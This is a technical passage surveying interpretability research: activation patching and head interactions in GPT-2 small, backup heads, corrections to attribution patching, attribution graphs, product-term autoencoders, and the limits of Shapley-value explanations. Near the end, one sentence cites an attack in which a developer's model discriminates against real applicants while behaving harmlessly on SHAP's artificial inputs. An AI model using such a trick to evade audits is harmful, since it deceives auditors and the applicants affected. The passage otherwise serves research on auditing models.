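In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt switches one word between singular and plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In larger versions of GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.15 for the indirect-object task and 0.10 for Greater-Than.

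The researchers also gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their clean values to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The formula predicts this when the average curvature stays about the same, because only δ_M changes. If δ_M and the other change shrank together, the interaction would shrink with the square of the distance.

Similar prompts make the two directions agree, but they can also hide important components. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, one name still repeats, and noising ranks all four of the circuit's induction heads outside the top 26. When the corrupted prompt uses three new names instead, noising ranks one of these heads second out of 144. The near-perfect agreement on closely matched prompts therefore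 describes a small part of the model's behaviour, much as a four-corner difference on a small rectangle describes a small part of a function's behaviour.

The interaction is also unusually small in some models that researchers use as benchmarks. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so its users know which components carry out each step. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

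Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Interactions can arise only when an operation combines the patched variable with another variable that also differs between the inputs, for example by comparing two counts. A method that ignores interaction could therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

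### Heads that cancel, and heads that need each other

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. In 2023, Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified 26 of these 144 heads as the circuit (the set of components that produces the behaviour) for the indirect-object task. The table shows the effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured for some of them, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

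| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name to the output (name mover) | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps to detect the repeated name (induction head) | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L8H6 | Directs name movers away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name (negative name mover) | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

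Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run (denoising) helps more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run (noising) does little damage, because the interaction cancels 89% of its pure effect. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) behaves the same way. L9H6 is more extreme, ranking second by denoising and 142nd by noising, because noising it improves the score.

L5H5 shows the opposite pattern, which resembles the product x₁x₂ near zero. Restoring it alone in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the other heads that work with its output have no repeated name to process. In a clean run, however, the head is essential. All nine heads in the circuit that help detect or locate the repeated name rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, at rank 19.

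Neither noising nor denoising is therefore the correct direction. Noising is now the usual choice, but using it alone would rank the strongest name mover twelfth. Running both gives the interaction as well as the two rankings. These results are averages across prompts, however, and for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation of the denoising effect was larger than the magnitude of its mean.

Interactions also occur between whole groups of heads. Replacing the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger replacement lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result does not come from a few unusual prompts.

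While the circuit is intact, the 118 heads outside it help the model, and corrupting them lowers the score by 1.44. Once the circuit's outputs are corrupted, those heads push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them raises the score by 1.08. The gap between these two effects, 2.52, is the four-corner difference between the two groups of heads. The usual test of a circuit removes everything outside it and checks how well the model still performs. Here that test measures only the drop of 1.44, so it doesn't show that the effect of the outside heads reverses when the circuit is corrupted.

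### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found some heads only by removing others first. They removed the three name movers together and looked for heads that then had a noticeable effect. They called eight of these heads backup name movers.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the effects of these heads depend on the name movers. Corrupting L10H2 in the intact model lowers the score by 0.05, so it ranks 29th and falls outside a circuit of 26 heads. With the name movers removed, corrupting it lowers the score by 0.31. L11H2 makes the right answer less likely in the intact model, with an effect of −0.36, but more likely with the name movers removed, with an effect of 0.24.

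A component's small effect therefore applies only to the state of the model in which it was measured. If someone tried to disable a behaviour by removing every head with a large measured effect, the backup heads, which looked unimportant in the intact model, could restore part of that behaviour.

Testing pairs of heads would not always reveal a backup head. Removing L9H9 alone changes the effect of L11H2 by less than 0.01, while removing all three name movers changes it by 0.60. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads but 487,344 groups of three, so searching all of them takes a lot of compute even in a model this small. Wang and colleagues could find the backup heads because they already had a hypothesis about which heads had the same function.

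The heads labeled "backup" also differ from one another. Three of the eight, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, behave much like name movers and have negative interactions with the rest of the model, but removing the name movers changes these three heads' effects by at most about 0.02. A head's interaction with the rest of the model shows that its effect depends on the state of the model, but not which components are responsible.

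Similar overlap exists between MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately. In the Greater-Than task, removing MLP1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so removing one at a time understates their joint importance.

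### Attribution patching and saturated attention

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a cheaper approximation. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the slope of the score with respect to that output:

estimated effect = slope · change in output

Two forward runs and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. But the slope comes from one state of the model, so the estimate can be close to zero when that state lies in a flat region.

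Attention makes this problem common. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 higher than the second's. Softmax then gives the first token a weight of 0.9997. If a patch lowers this difference from 8 to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at the starting point is only 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a change of about −0.003.

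According to a rule of thumb in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α). In the example, the second token has a weight of 0.00034, so the required change is about 8. In the paper's experiments, replacing a component's whole state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen, so changes in attention mattered little for those patches. They mattered much more for patches along a learned direction, which can move a score far enough to change where a head attends.

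Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues diagnosed the attention problem in 2024. Their method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights exactly. It also addresses a second source of false negatives, in which a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

### Later corrections to attribution patching

Researchers have developed several ways to correct attribution patching, but no single method has replaced it. Some of the newest corrections still start from the plain estimate.

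Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the response of later layers. If δ is the change in a component's output and H is the Hessian of the score with respect to that output, the main part of the error is

½ δᵀ H δ

One more backward pass is enough to compute this term. The curvature must include the rest of the network. In three families of models, this full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

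A correction at a single point can still fail in a flat region. In the attention example, adding the curvature term changes the estimate from −0.003 to −0.02, but the true change is −0.88. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into several steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each. With five steps, the estimate becomes −0.95. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

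They also provide a warning signal, which is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the original estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the ratio is 5, so it would correctly flag the head even though the one-step correction barely helps.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors for many components have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error, and shifts the remaining estimates by that amount. It then uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

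On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, and corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. A shared correction works for errors that most components share, but a backup head with an unusual error would still need its own exact measurement.

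Some models need such checks more than others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots. The correlation between the two was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but activation patching found a negative effect.

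All these corrections apply to patching one component at a time. Accurate estimates of two heads' individual effects do not give their joint effect. Zhang and Wang note that patching components together adds a curvature term for every pair, and that the number of computations needed to measure these terms would grow with the square of the number of components.

### Curvature where two pathways meet

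*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* analyses one such pairwise term. Two earlier components send messages that add up at the input of the same later component. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in the messages when each is patched, and let Q be the Hessian of the score with respect to the shared input in the clean run. For small changes,

interaction ≈ d₁ᵀ Q d₂

with an error that shrinks with the cube of the size of the changes. This is the local counterpart of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' formula. It uses the curvature at one corner of the parallelogram instead of the average over the whole of it.

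The difference is large when attention is saturated. In the earlier example, suppose patching either of two heads lowers the gap between the attention scores by 5. Either patch alone leaves the first token's weight at 0.95, but both together reduce it to 0.12. The four-corner difference is −0.79, while the formula based on the clean run gives −0.008. Someone using the local formula would conclude that the two heads hardly interact.

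The paper limits its result to two messages that enter the same input at the same position in the text. The result also assumes a smooth score, so it does not apply at points where ReLU is not differentiable or to a score that records only the most likely token. The paper also notes that an interaction may still appear in higher-order terms when the local term is zero.

In the accompanying experiments, the researchers trained a graph neural network to identify circuits in 16 small transformers whose circuits they already knew. A graph neural network passes information between connected parts of a graph. Its median score was 0.946 with these connections and 0.926 without them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The connections appear to help, but the researchers caution that interaction between pathways may not be the reason.

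### Attribution graphs and inactive features

Attention heads and MLPs often do several unrelated jobs, so many researchers work with learned features instead. They train a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to reproduce what an MLP computes.

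In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used such features to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. They replaced the MLPs with a transcoder whose features can contribute to several later layers. For the prompt they wanted to explain, they added back what the transcoder failed to reproduce, and froze the attention weights and normalisation denominators.

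With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum with one term for each earlier feature. A connection in the graph has the strength

activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

The input to a feature is therefore additive by construction, so interactions can enter only through the threshold that determines whether the feature is active or through the parts that the method freezes.

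The threshold creates a flat region. Suppose a feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1. The text contributes 3 and a second feature contributes −4, so the total is −1 and the first feature stays inactive. A small change in the second feature has no effect, but removing it would raise the input to 3 and activate the first feature.

The graph for this prompt omits the suppression because its nodes include only active features. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source implementation, likewise computes effects only for features with nonzero activity. A reader of the graph could see that the suppressing feature is active, but not that it keeps another feature inactive. The suppressed feature would appear as a node on a prompt where the suppressing feature is inactive, so comparing graphs from different prompts can reveal the suppression. Researchers can also look for it by setting the suppressing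 feature to zero and rerunning the model.

Attribution graphs can also miss interactions through attention. A feature may determine which earlier word a head attends to, but the graph treats the attention pattern as fixed. In one example, the model completed an acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, "National" had little influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word affects the output mainly by changing attention.

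### Weights that hold across prompts

The weight between two features exists whether or not either is active. In the example above, searching the weights would find the connection of −4 even on prompts where the suppressed feature is never active. Weights therefore seem a natural way to extend the analysis from one prompt to the whole model.

In practice, the weights between features are hard to interpret. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so features overlap, and many pairs of features have non-zero weights that don't meaningfully affect the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call this weight interference and found that the raw weights were often less interpretable than the graphs, but they did use weights to explain how a model adds small numbers.

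Weights alone also cannot show that two features interact. Both features could contribute to a third that stays well above its threshold on every relevant prompt, in which case their contributions add. Whether they interact depends on how often their combined input crosses the threshold, which depends on the prompts as well as the weights.

Earlier methods faced the same difficulty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued in 2024 that circuits built from sparse autoencoder features either become too large or fail to separate behaviour on one input from behaviour in general. They proposed transcoders as a remedy. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended Ameisen and colleagues' work on attribution graphs.

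### Product terms between features

An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's internal state as a weighted sum of features, so the features cannot interact in the reconstruction. If "star" and "coffee" are features, their joint contribution is always the sum of their separate ones, even when the text is about Starbucks. The autoencoder needs a separate feature to represent Starbucks.

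Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of two and three features to the sum:

reconstruction = constant + Σ aᵢzᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i, and aᵢ, bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are learned directions in the model's internal space. The four-corner difference for two features now depends on bᵢⱼ. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds all the product terms from a small set of shared directions. For GPT-2 small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

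Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a single feature could identify properties such as a text's language or topic. Across four language models and three kinds of autoencoder, PolySAE raised the average score by about 8 percentage points. In one example, the product of a "star" feature and a "coffee" feature was associated with text about Starbucks. In another, the product of "genetic" and "mod" was associated with genetic modification. They also report in the conference abstract that pushing a model's internal state along the learned product directions steers its output towards the combined meaning.

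Adding product terms did not make the reconstructions more accurate. The error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and equal to two decimal places in two. An additive decoder with enough features can apparently describe the internal states about as well, so the main evidence for the product terms is that they make individual features more informative.

Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether the product terms only reflect which features tend to occur together. The correlation between a pair's interaction strength and how often the pair was active together was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary autoencoder features. The low correlation rules out simple co-occurrence as the explanation, but it doesn't show that the interactions are meaningful, because arbitrary weights would also have a correlation near zero.

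A product in the reconstruction is also different from an interaction in the language model's output. Later layers can combine two features nonlinearly even if an additive decoder describes the current layer perfectly. Testing for this requires changing both features and computing the four-corner difference of the output.

### Training features to interact less

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to reduce interaction, the opposite of PolySAE's approach. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with one set of features. At each MLP neuron, the method finds the feature that contributes most to the neuron's input and treats all other features' contributions as potential interaction.

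In a standard crosscoder, the largest contribution made up 30% of the total on average. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With the penalty, keeping only the largest contribution at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance achieved with all features, compared with 10% without it.

This measure gives only an upper limit on the error, so it can be above zero for features that do not interact. If two features both contribute to a ReLU neuron that stays above zero, their effects add exactly, but the measure still records the smaller contribution. A low value is therefore more informative than a high one, because a neuron whose input depends on only one feature cannot make two features interact. The paper covers only the MLP layers, so features with low scores may still interact through attention or normalisation.

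### From small models to larger ones

The identity linking the two directions of patching is algebraic, so it holds for a model of any size, but the sizes of the interactions can change between models. On the indirect-object task, the agreement between the noising and denoising rankings fell from 0.509 in GPT-2 small to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The rankings can diverge further as models grow, although one model family and two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

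The detailed descriptions of heads' roles come from studies of GPT-2 small, one of the few models in which researchers have also removed heads in groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that heads in other models may not form groups with such distinct roles. An interaction would then mix several relationships and be harder to interpret.

PolySAE's gain, averaged across the three kinds of autoencoder, was 11.7 percentage points for GPT-2 small, 9.5 for Pythia-410M, 8.5 for Pythia-1.4B and 3.3 for Gemma-2-2B. The gain was smallest in the largest model, but the models also differ in training data and in the layer tested, so size may not be the cause. The crosscoder study mainly used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The trade-off between accuracy and interaction looked similar in larger models, but the researchers did not test models close to the frontier.

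Attribution patching has the strongest evidence at larger scales. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's correction worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters and tens of thousands of neurons per layer, but it estimates each neuron's effect separately. A layer with 20,000 neurons has about 200 million pairs, and testing them all would still miss a backup component that appears only after three other components fail.

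## What an explanation of one prediction can say about the whole model

People affected by a model's decisions rarely see the whole model and are more likely to see an explanation of one prediction. This explanation is often a list that assigns part of the output to each feature. The list can be correct and still reveal little about how the model behaves on other inputs.

### Shapley values for one prediction

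The most widely used credits are Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a prediction, the members are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a reference output. SHAP is the standard method for computing Shapley values.

In the invented bicycle example, the model predicts 480 rentals at 8:00 on a working day and 350 at noon on a day off. To get from the second input to the first, the hour and working day features can be changed in either order. Changing the hour first lowers the prediction from 350 to 110, a contribution of −240. Changing it second raises the prediction from 200 to 480, a contribution of 280. The hour's Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 20. Working day contributes −150 if changed first and 370 if changed second, so its Shapley value is 110. The two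 values add up to 130, the difference between the predictions.

Changing the hour moves the prediction by at least 240 rentals either way, but the hour gets a small credit because its effects have opposite signs on the two kinds of day and nearly cancel.

SHAP usually takes the whole data set as its reference. Let v(S) be the average prediction when the features in the set S keep their values from the input and the others take their values from a random row of the data. With d features, the Shapley value of feature 1 is

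φ₁ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with feature 1 added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature 1. With two features, both fractions are ½.

### A value of zero for a feature that matters

Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, use the function

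f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂

Suppose the features are independent and have mean zero. The average prediction is then 0 with neither feature fixed, x₁ with only x₁ fixed, and x₂ with only x₂ fixed. So

φ₁ = ½(x₁ − 0) + ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ − x₂) = x₁(1 + x₂)

At x₂ = −1 this is zero for every value of x₁. But the slope of f in x₁ is 1 + 2x₂, which is −1 at that point and averages +1 over the data. Reading the zero as "x₁ does not matter" would be wrong for this input and for the model as a whole.

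The opposite mistake is possible at x₂ = −0.5. The slope in x₁ is zero there, so changing x₁ has no effect, yet the Shapley value is x₁/2.

Comparing many inputs would reveal the interaction, because inputs with the same x₁ would have different Shapley values for x₁. Hiabu and colleagues reply that this does not correct the misleading value at any one input. They also point out that SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may not occur in the data. Two models that agree on every real input can therefore have different Shapley values for those inputs.

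### The link with additive models

Shapley values are computed from a rule v that assigns a number v(S) to each set S of features. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) consider any rule for which v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S and equals the prediction when S contains every feature. They prove that each such rule corresponds to exactly one way of writing the model f as a constant plus terms for single features, pairs, triples and so on. Shapley values combine these terms into one number per feature.

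The term for feature 1 is v({1}) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The term for features 1 and 2 is

f₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

If f has only two features, this is the average four-corner difference between the input and a random row of the data. Adding up all the terms that use only features in S gives back the rule.

The Shapley value then has a simple form:

φ₁ = f₁ + ½ Σ f₁ⱼ + ⅓ Σ f₁ⱼₖ + …

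Shapley values split each interaction equally among the features involved, so the values alone cannot show how much of a feature's share came from interactions. At (1, 1), for example, Hiabu and colleagues' function and the additive function 2x₁ + 2x₂ both predict 4 and give each feature a Shapley value of 2.

Bordt and von Luxburg propose n-Shapley values, which credit groups of up to n features as well as single features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case n = 1, and setting n to the number of features gives every term in the model's decomposition. If the model has no interaction among more than n features, the n-Shapley values match its terms exactly. For an additive model, ordinary SHAP recovers each feature's curve, shifted to have mean zero, even when the features are correlated. Each explanation gives one point on each curve, so explaining many inputs traces out the curves.

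High-order terms are hard to estimate from data. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to estimate them for a checkerboard function, which alternates between 0 and 1 from cell to cell. They could estimate the interaction precisely when it involved three features. With seven, they could reliably detect it, but a precise estimate would have needed too many samples. Using too few samples also produced false lower-order terms.

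### Listing every interaction

Hiabu and colleagues argue that a local explanation that includes all interactions is already a global one. In their example with independent features, f is the sum of the terms x₁, x₂ and 2x₁x₂. The first term depends only on x₁, while the Shapley value of the first feature, x₁(1 + x₂), also depends on x₂. Anyone who knows all the terms as functions can add them up to get f at every input.

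This argument applies to the functions, not to their values at one input. At (1, −1), the complete list of values is 1, −1 and −2. An additive function would give 0 instead of −2, so the features must interact somewhere, but the −2 does not determine how they interact at other inputs.

The number of terms roughly doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at 30 features. Hiabu and colleagues reduce the work for tree ensembles by treating each tree separately. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, they need 10 averages instead of the 31 required for all five features together. They consider the full calculation infeasible for models that have many inputs and are not sums of such small parts.

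Looking for interactions among more than two features can be worthwhile. In a model of the bicycle data, hour and temperature interacted more strongly on days off than on working days, which a list of pairwise interactions would not have shown.

### What attributions cannot show

A single list of credits can mislead even when no features interact. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties:

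- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline distribution.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions.

The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1 and the input is x = 0. The feature receives a credit of 0 in both f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, although the first model rises with x and the second falls. A third model is 0 within 0.2 of the input and falls by 3.125 per unit of distance beyond that. Its average is −1, so the feature receives a credit of 1, although small changes in the feature do not change the prediction.

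The general theorem assumes that the baseline distribution gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the question concerns. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours in question inside that neighbourhood with linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any credit, some model in the class has both. A test that uses only the credits therefore cannot reliably tell a rising model from a falling one, or a sensitive model from an insensitive one. If the test is right at least a fraction p of the time for every rising model, then for some falling model it is right at most a fraction 1 − p of the time, which is no better than random guessing.

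All the models constructed in the proof are additive. The theorem is compatible with Bordt and von Luxburg's result because one point on a curve does not determine its slope. Interactions add another source of error, but this one occurs without them.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks for each of eight data sets. They checked how well each method could tell whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, slopes and related local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

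Some questions escape the theorem:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods describe it correctly.
- If the change is small enough, the slope shows whether the output responds.
- If it is possible to run the model on other inputs, one can test the change directly.

Direct testing can require many model evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output can change no faster than its inputs. About 20,000 evaluations would detect such a response with a probability above 90%, without false positives. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

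SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's properties, and the theorem limits what people can infer from SHAP's results. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable properties.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

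### Knowledge that makes an explanation informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) counts an explanation of a prediction as informative only if it narrows down the model's possible predictions at other inputs further than the prediction alone does.

If the model could be any differentiable function, its slopes at one input are not informative, because for any values chosen at finitely many other inputs, some differentiable function takes those values and has the same prediction and slopes at the original input. SHAP values are also not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Günther and colleagues extend these results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem.

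Both kinds of explanation become informative for simpler models, such as trees of limited depth or functions with small slopes and curvature. Suppose the slope in one feature is 3 and its second derivative never exceeds 2 in absolute value. Raising the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.29 and 0.31. Without a limit on the curvature, the same step could change the output by any amount. That limit has to come from the model's design or from separate tests, since it cannot be found from the slope at one input.

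### When nearby behaviour is enough

Many questions concern only one input and others close to it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application from someone with an income of 30,000. The bank can find out whether the model would have approved the loan at 31,000 by running it once more with that income. An interaction that affects only applicants with ten times the income is irrelevant to this question.

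A global summary can be worse than a local explanation for advising an individual. In Hiabu and colleagues' example, the average slope in x₁ is +1, but raising x₁ lowers the output for someone with x₂ = −1.

An explanation of one prediction must examine a range of inputs that includes the change being considered. The slope at an income of 30,000 may not predict the effect of raising income to 45,000. In models that divide their inputs into regions, even a small change can cross a boundary and make the prediction jump in a way the slope doesn't show. Running the model at the proposed income avoids both problems.

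Günther and colleagues see less of a problem when developers use local explanations for debugging than when people rely on them in legal disputes. A developer can test a misleading explanation against the model, while an applicant usually has no access to it. Günther and colleagues also cite work by Freiesleben and colleagues that found such explanations insufficient for contesting a decision. The case for local explanations is therefore strongest when the person can also request predictions for specific alternative inputs.

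### Claims that cover every input

An audit often tests a claim such as "the model never treats an applicant worse because of ethnicity". Explaining individual predictions can disprove this claim with one counterexample but does not prove it, even after a thousand harmless explanations. A dishonest developer can also hide discrimination from SHAP, which runs the model on artificial inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves harmlessly on those artificial inputs.

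Combining local explanations does not necessarily summarize the model well. Tan and colleagues built global curves for their loan-scoring network by averaging SHAP values or slopes. The typical error in reproducing the network's output was 4.8 with SHAP values and 5.9 with slopes, compared with 1.7 for their additive model. On a set of credit data, however, the errors were all between 0.14 and 0.16.

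Certifying that a feature has no influence is harder than it looks. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature's SHAP value can be zero on all the data even though the model depends on it. Their example uses data on a ring, but a smaller one works by hand. Suppose (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up a quarter of the data, and the model is

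f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 8x₁x₂

On all four points the prediction equals x₁. But if x₁ keeps its value and x₂ comes from a random row, the average prediction is −x₁, because x₂ is 1 in a quarter of the rows. In the Shapley value, this average effect cancels the effect at the data point itself:

φ₁ = ½(−x₁) + ½(x₁ − 8x₁x₂) = −4x₁x₂

Every data point has at least one feature equal to zero, so φ₁ is zero throughout the data. Discarding x₁ for this reason would remove everything that determines the predictions.

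Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. In the example, shuffling can produce the point (1, 1), where φ₁ is −4. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of the observed feature values exactly when the model does not depend on that feature over those combinations. They also give versions of the guarantee for small average SHAP values and for KernelSHAP, the most common way to approximate SHAP values. The guarantee does not cover values outside the range of the data.

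The same model shows that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict. The rule "the output is x₁" is correct at all four data points, so the predictions there give no sign that the rule fails at (1, 1), where it predicts 1 and the model outputs −7.

Editing a model also requires knowing how the feature behaves throughout it. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries that rose by 1 unit for each weekly working hour, with an extra 20 units for men. Men worked 40 hours on average and women 30. They wanted to remove the extra 20 units but keep the difference due to working hours.

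Training a new model without the sex feature left the median gap in predicted salary at 29.79 units, because working hours were related closely enough to sex to serve as a substitute. Removing every term that contained sex from the original model, including its interactions, reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units that the difference in hours would produce. The method assumes that sex affects hours and salary, and that hours affect salary. On real census data, where the causes are unknown, the same edit reduced the gap in the model's output from 0.13 to 0.05, compared with 0.07 after retraining without the sex feature.

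### What to report

Sarpong and Commey published a proposed reporting checklist for attributions in July 2026. One reason for a checklist is that attribution methods often disagree. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the feature rankings for the same prediction had a median correlation below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is because the methods measure different things.

The checklist has ten items:

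1. The model and the exact output explained, such as a logit or a probability
2. What counts as a feature, and how the results are displayed
3. The baseline or reference distribution
4. What it means for a feature to be absent
5. The path or sampling method
6. The mathematical properties that the method satisfies
7. The approximation error and any randomness
8. Checks that the explanation changes when the model's weights or training labels are randomised
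9. A measure of how well the explanation matches the model, and one of its stability
10. Known weaknesses that apply

In one example for a credit model, the output is the probability of default, the features are 14 columns and the reference is 1,000 training rows. The example includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, which affects how SHAP divides attribution between them.

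The checklist has no entry for the region in which a conclusion should hold or for the inputs that nobody tested. A claim that two features do not interact must include both. The table gives an invented example for hour and temperature in a bicycle model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Output scale | Predicted rentals per hour, not their logarithm |
| Region | Hours from 7:00 onwards and temperatures from 5 °C to 25 °C |
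| Baseline | A second random training row from the same region |
| Input distribution | Training rows from 2011 and 2012, with all other features kept at the first row's values |
| Search and result | 10,000 random pairs of rows, with no four-corner difference above 3 rentals |
| Not searched | Earlier hours, other temperatures, and combinations of the remaining features that are absent from the data |

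Given this result, the earlier sampling calculation makes it unlikely that more than about 0.03% of such pairs have a difference above 3 rentals.
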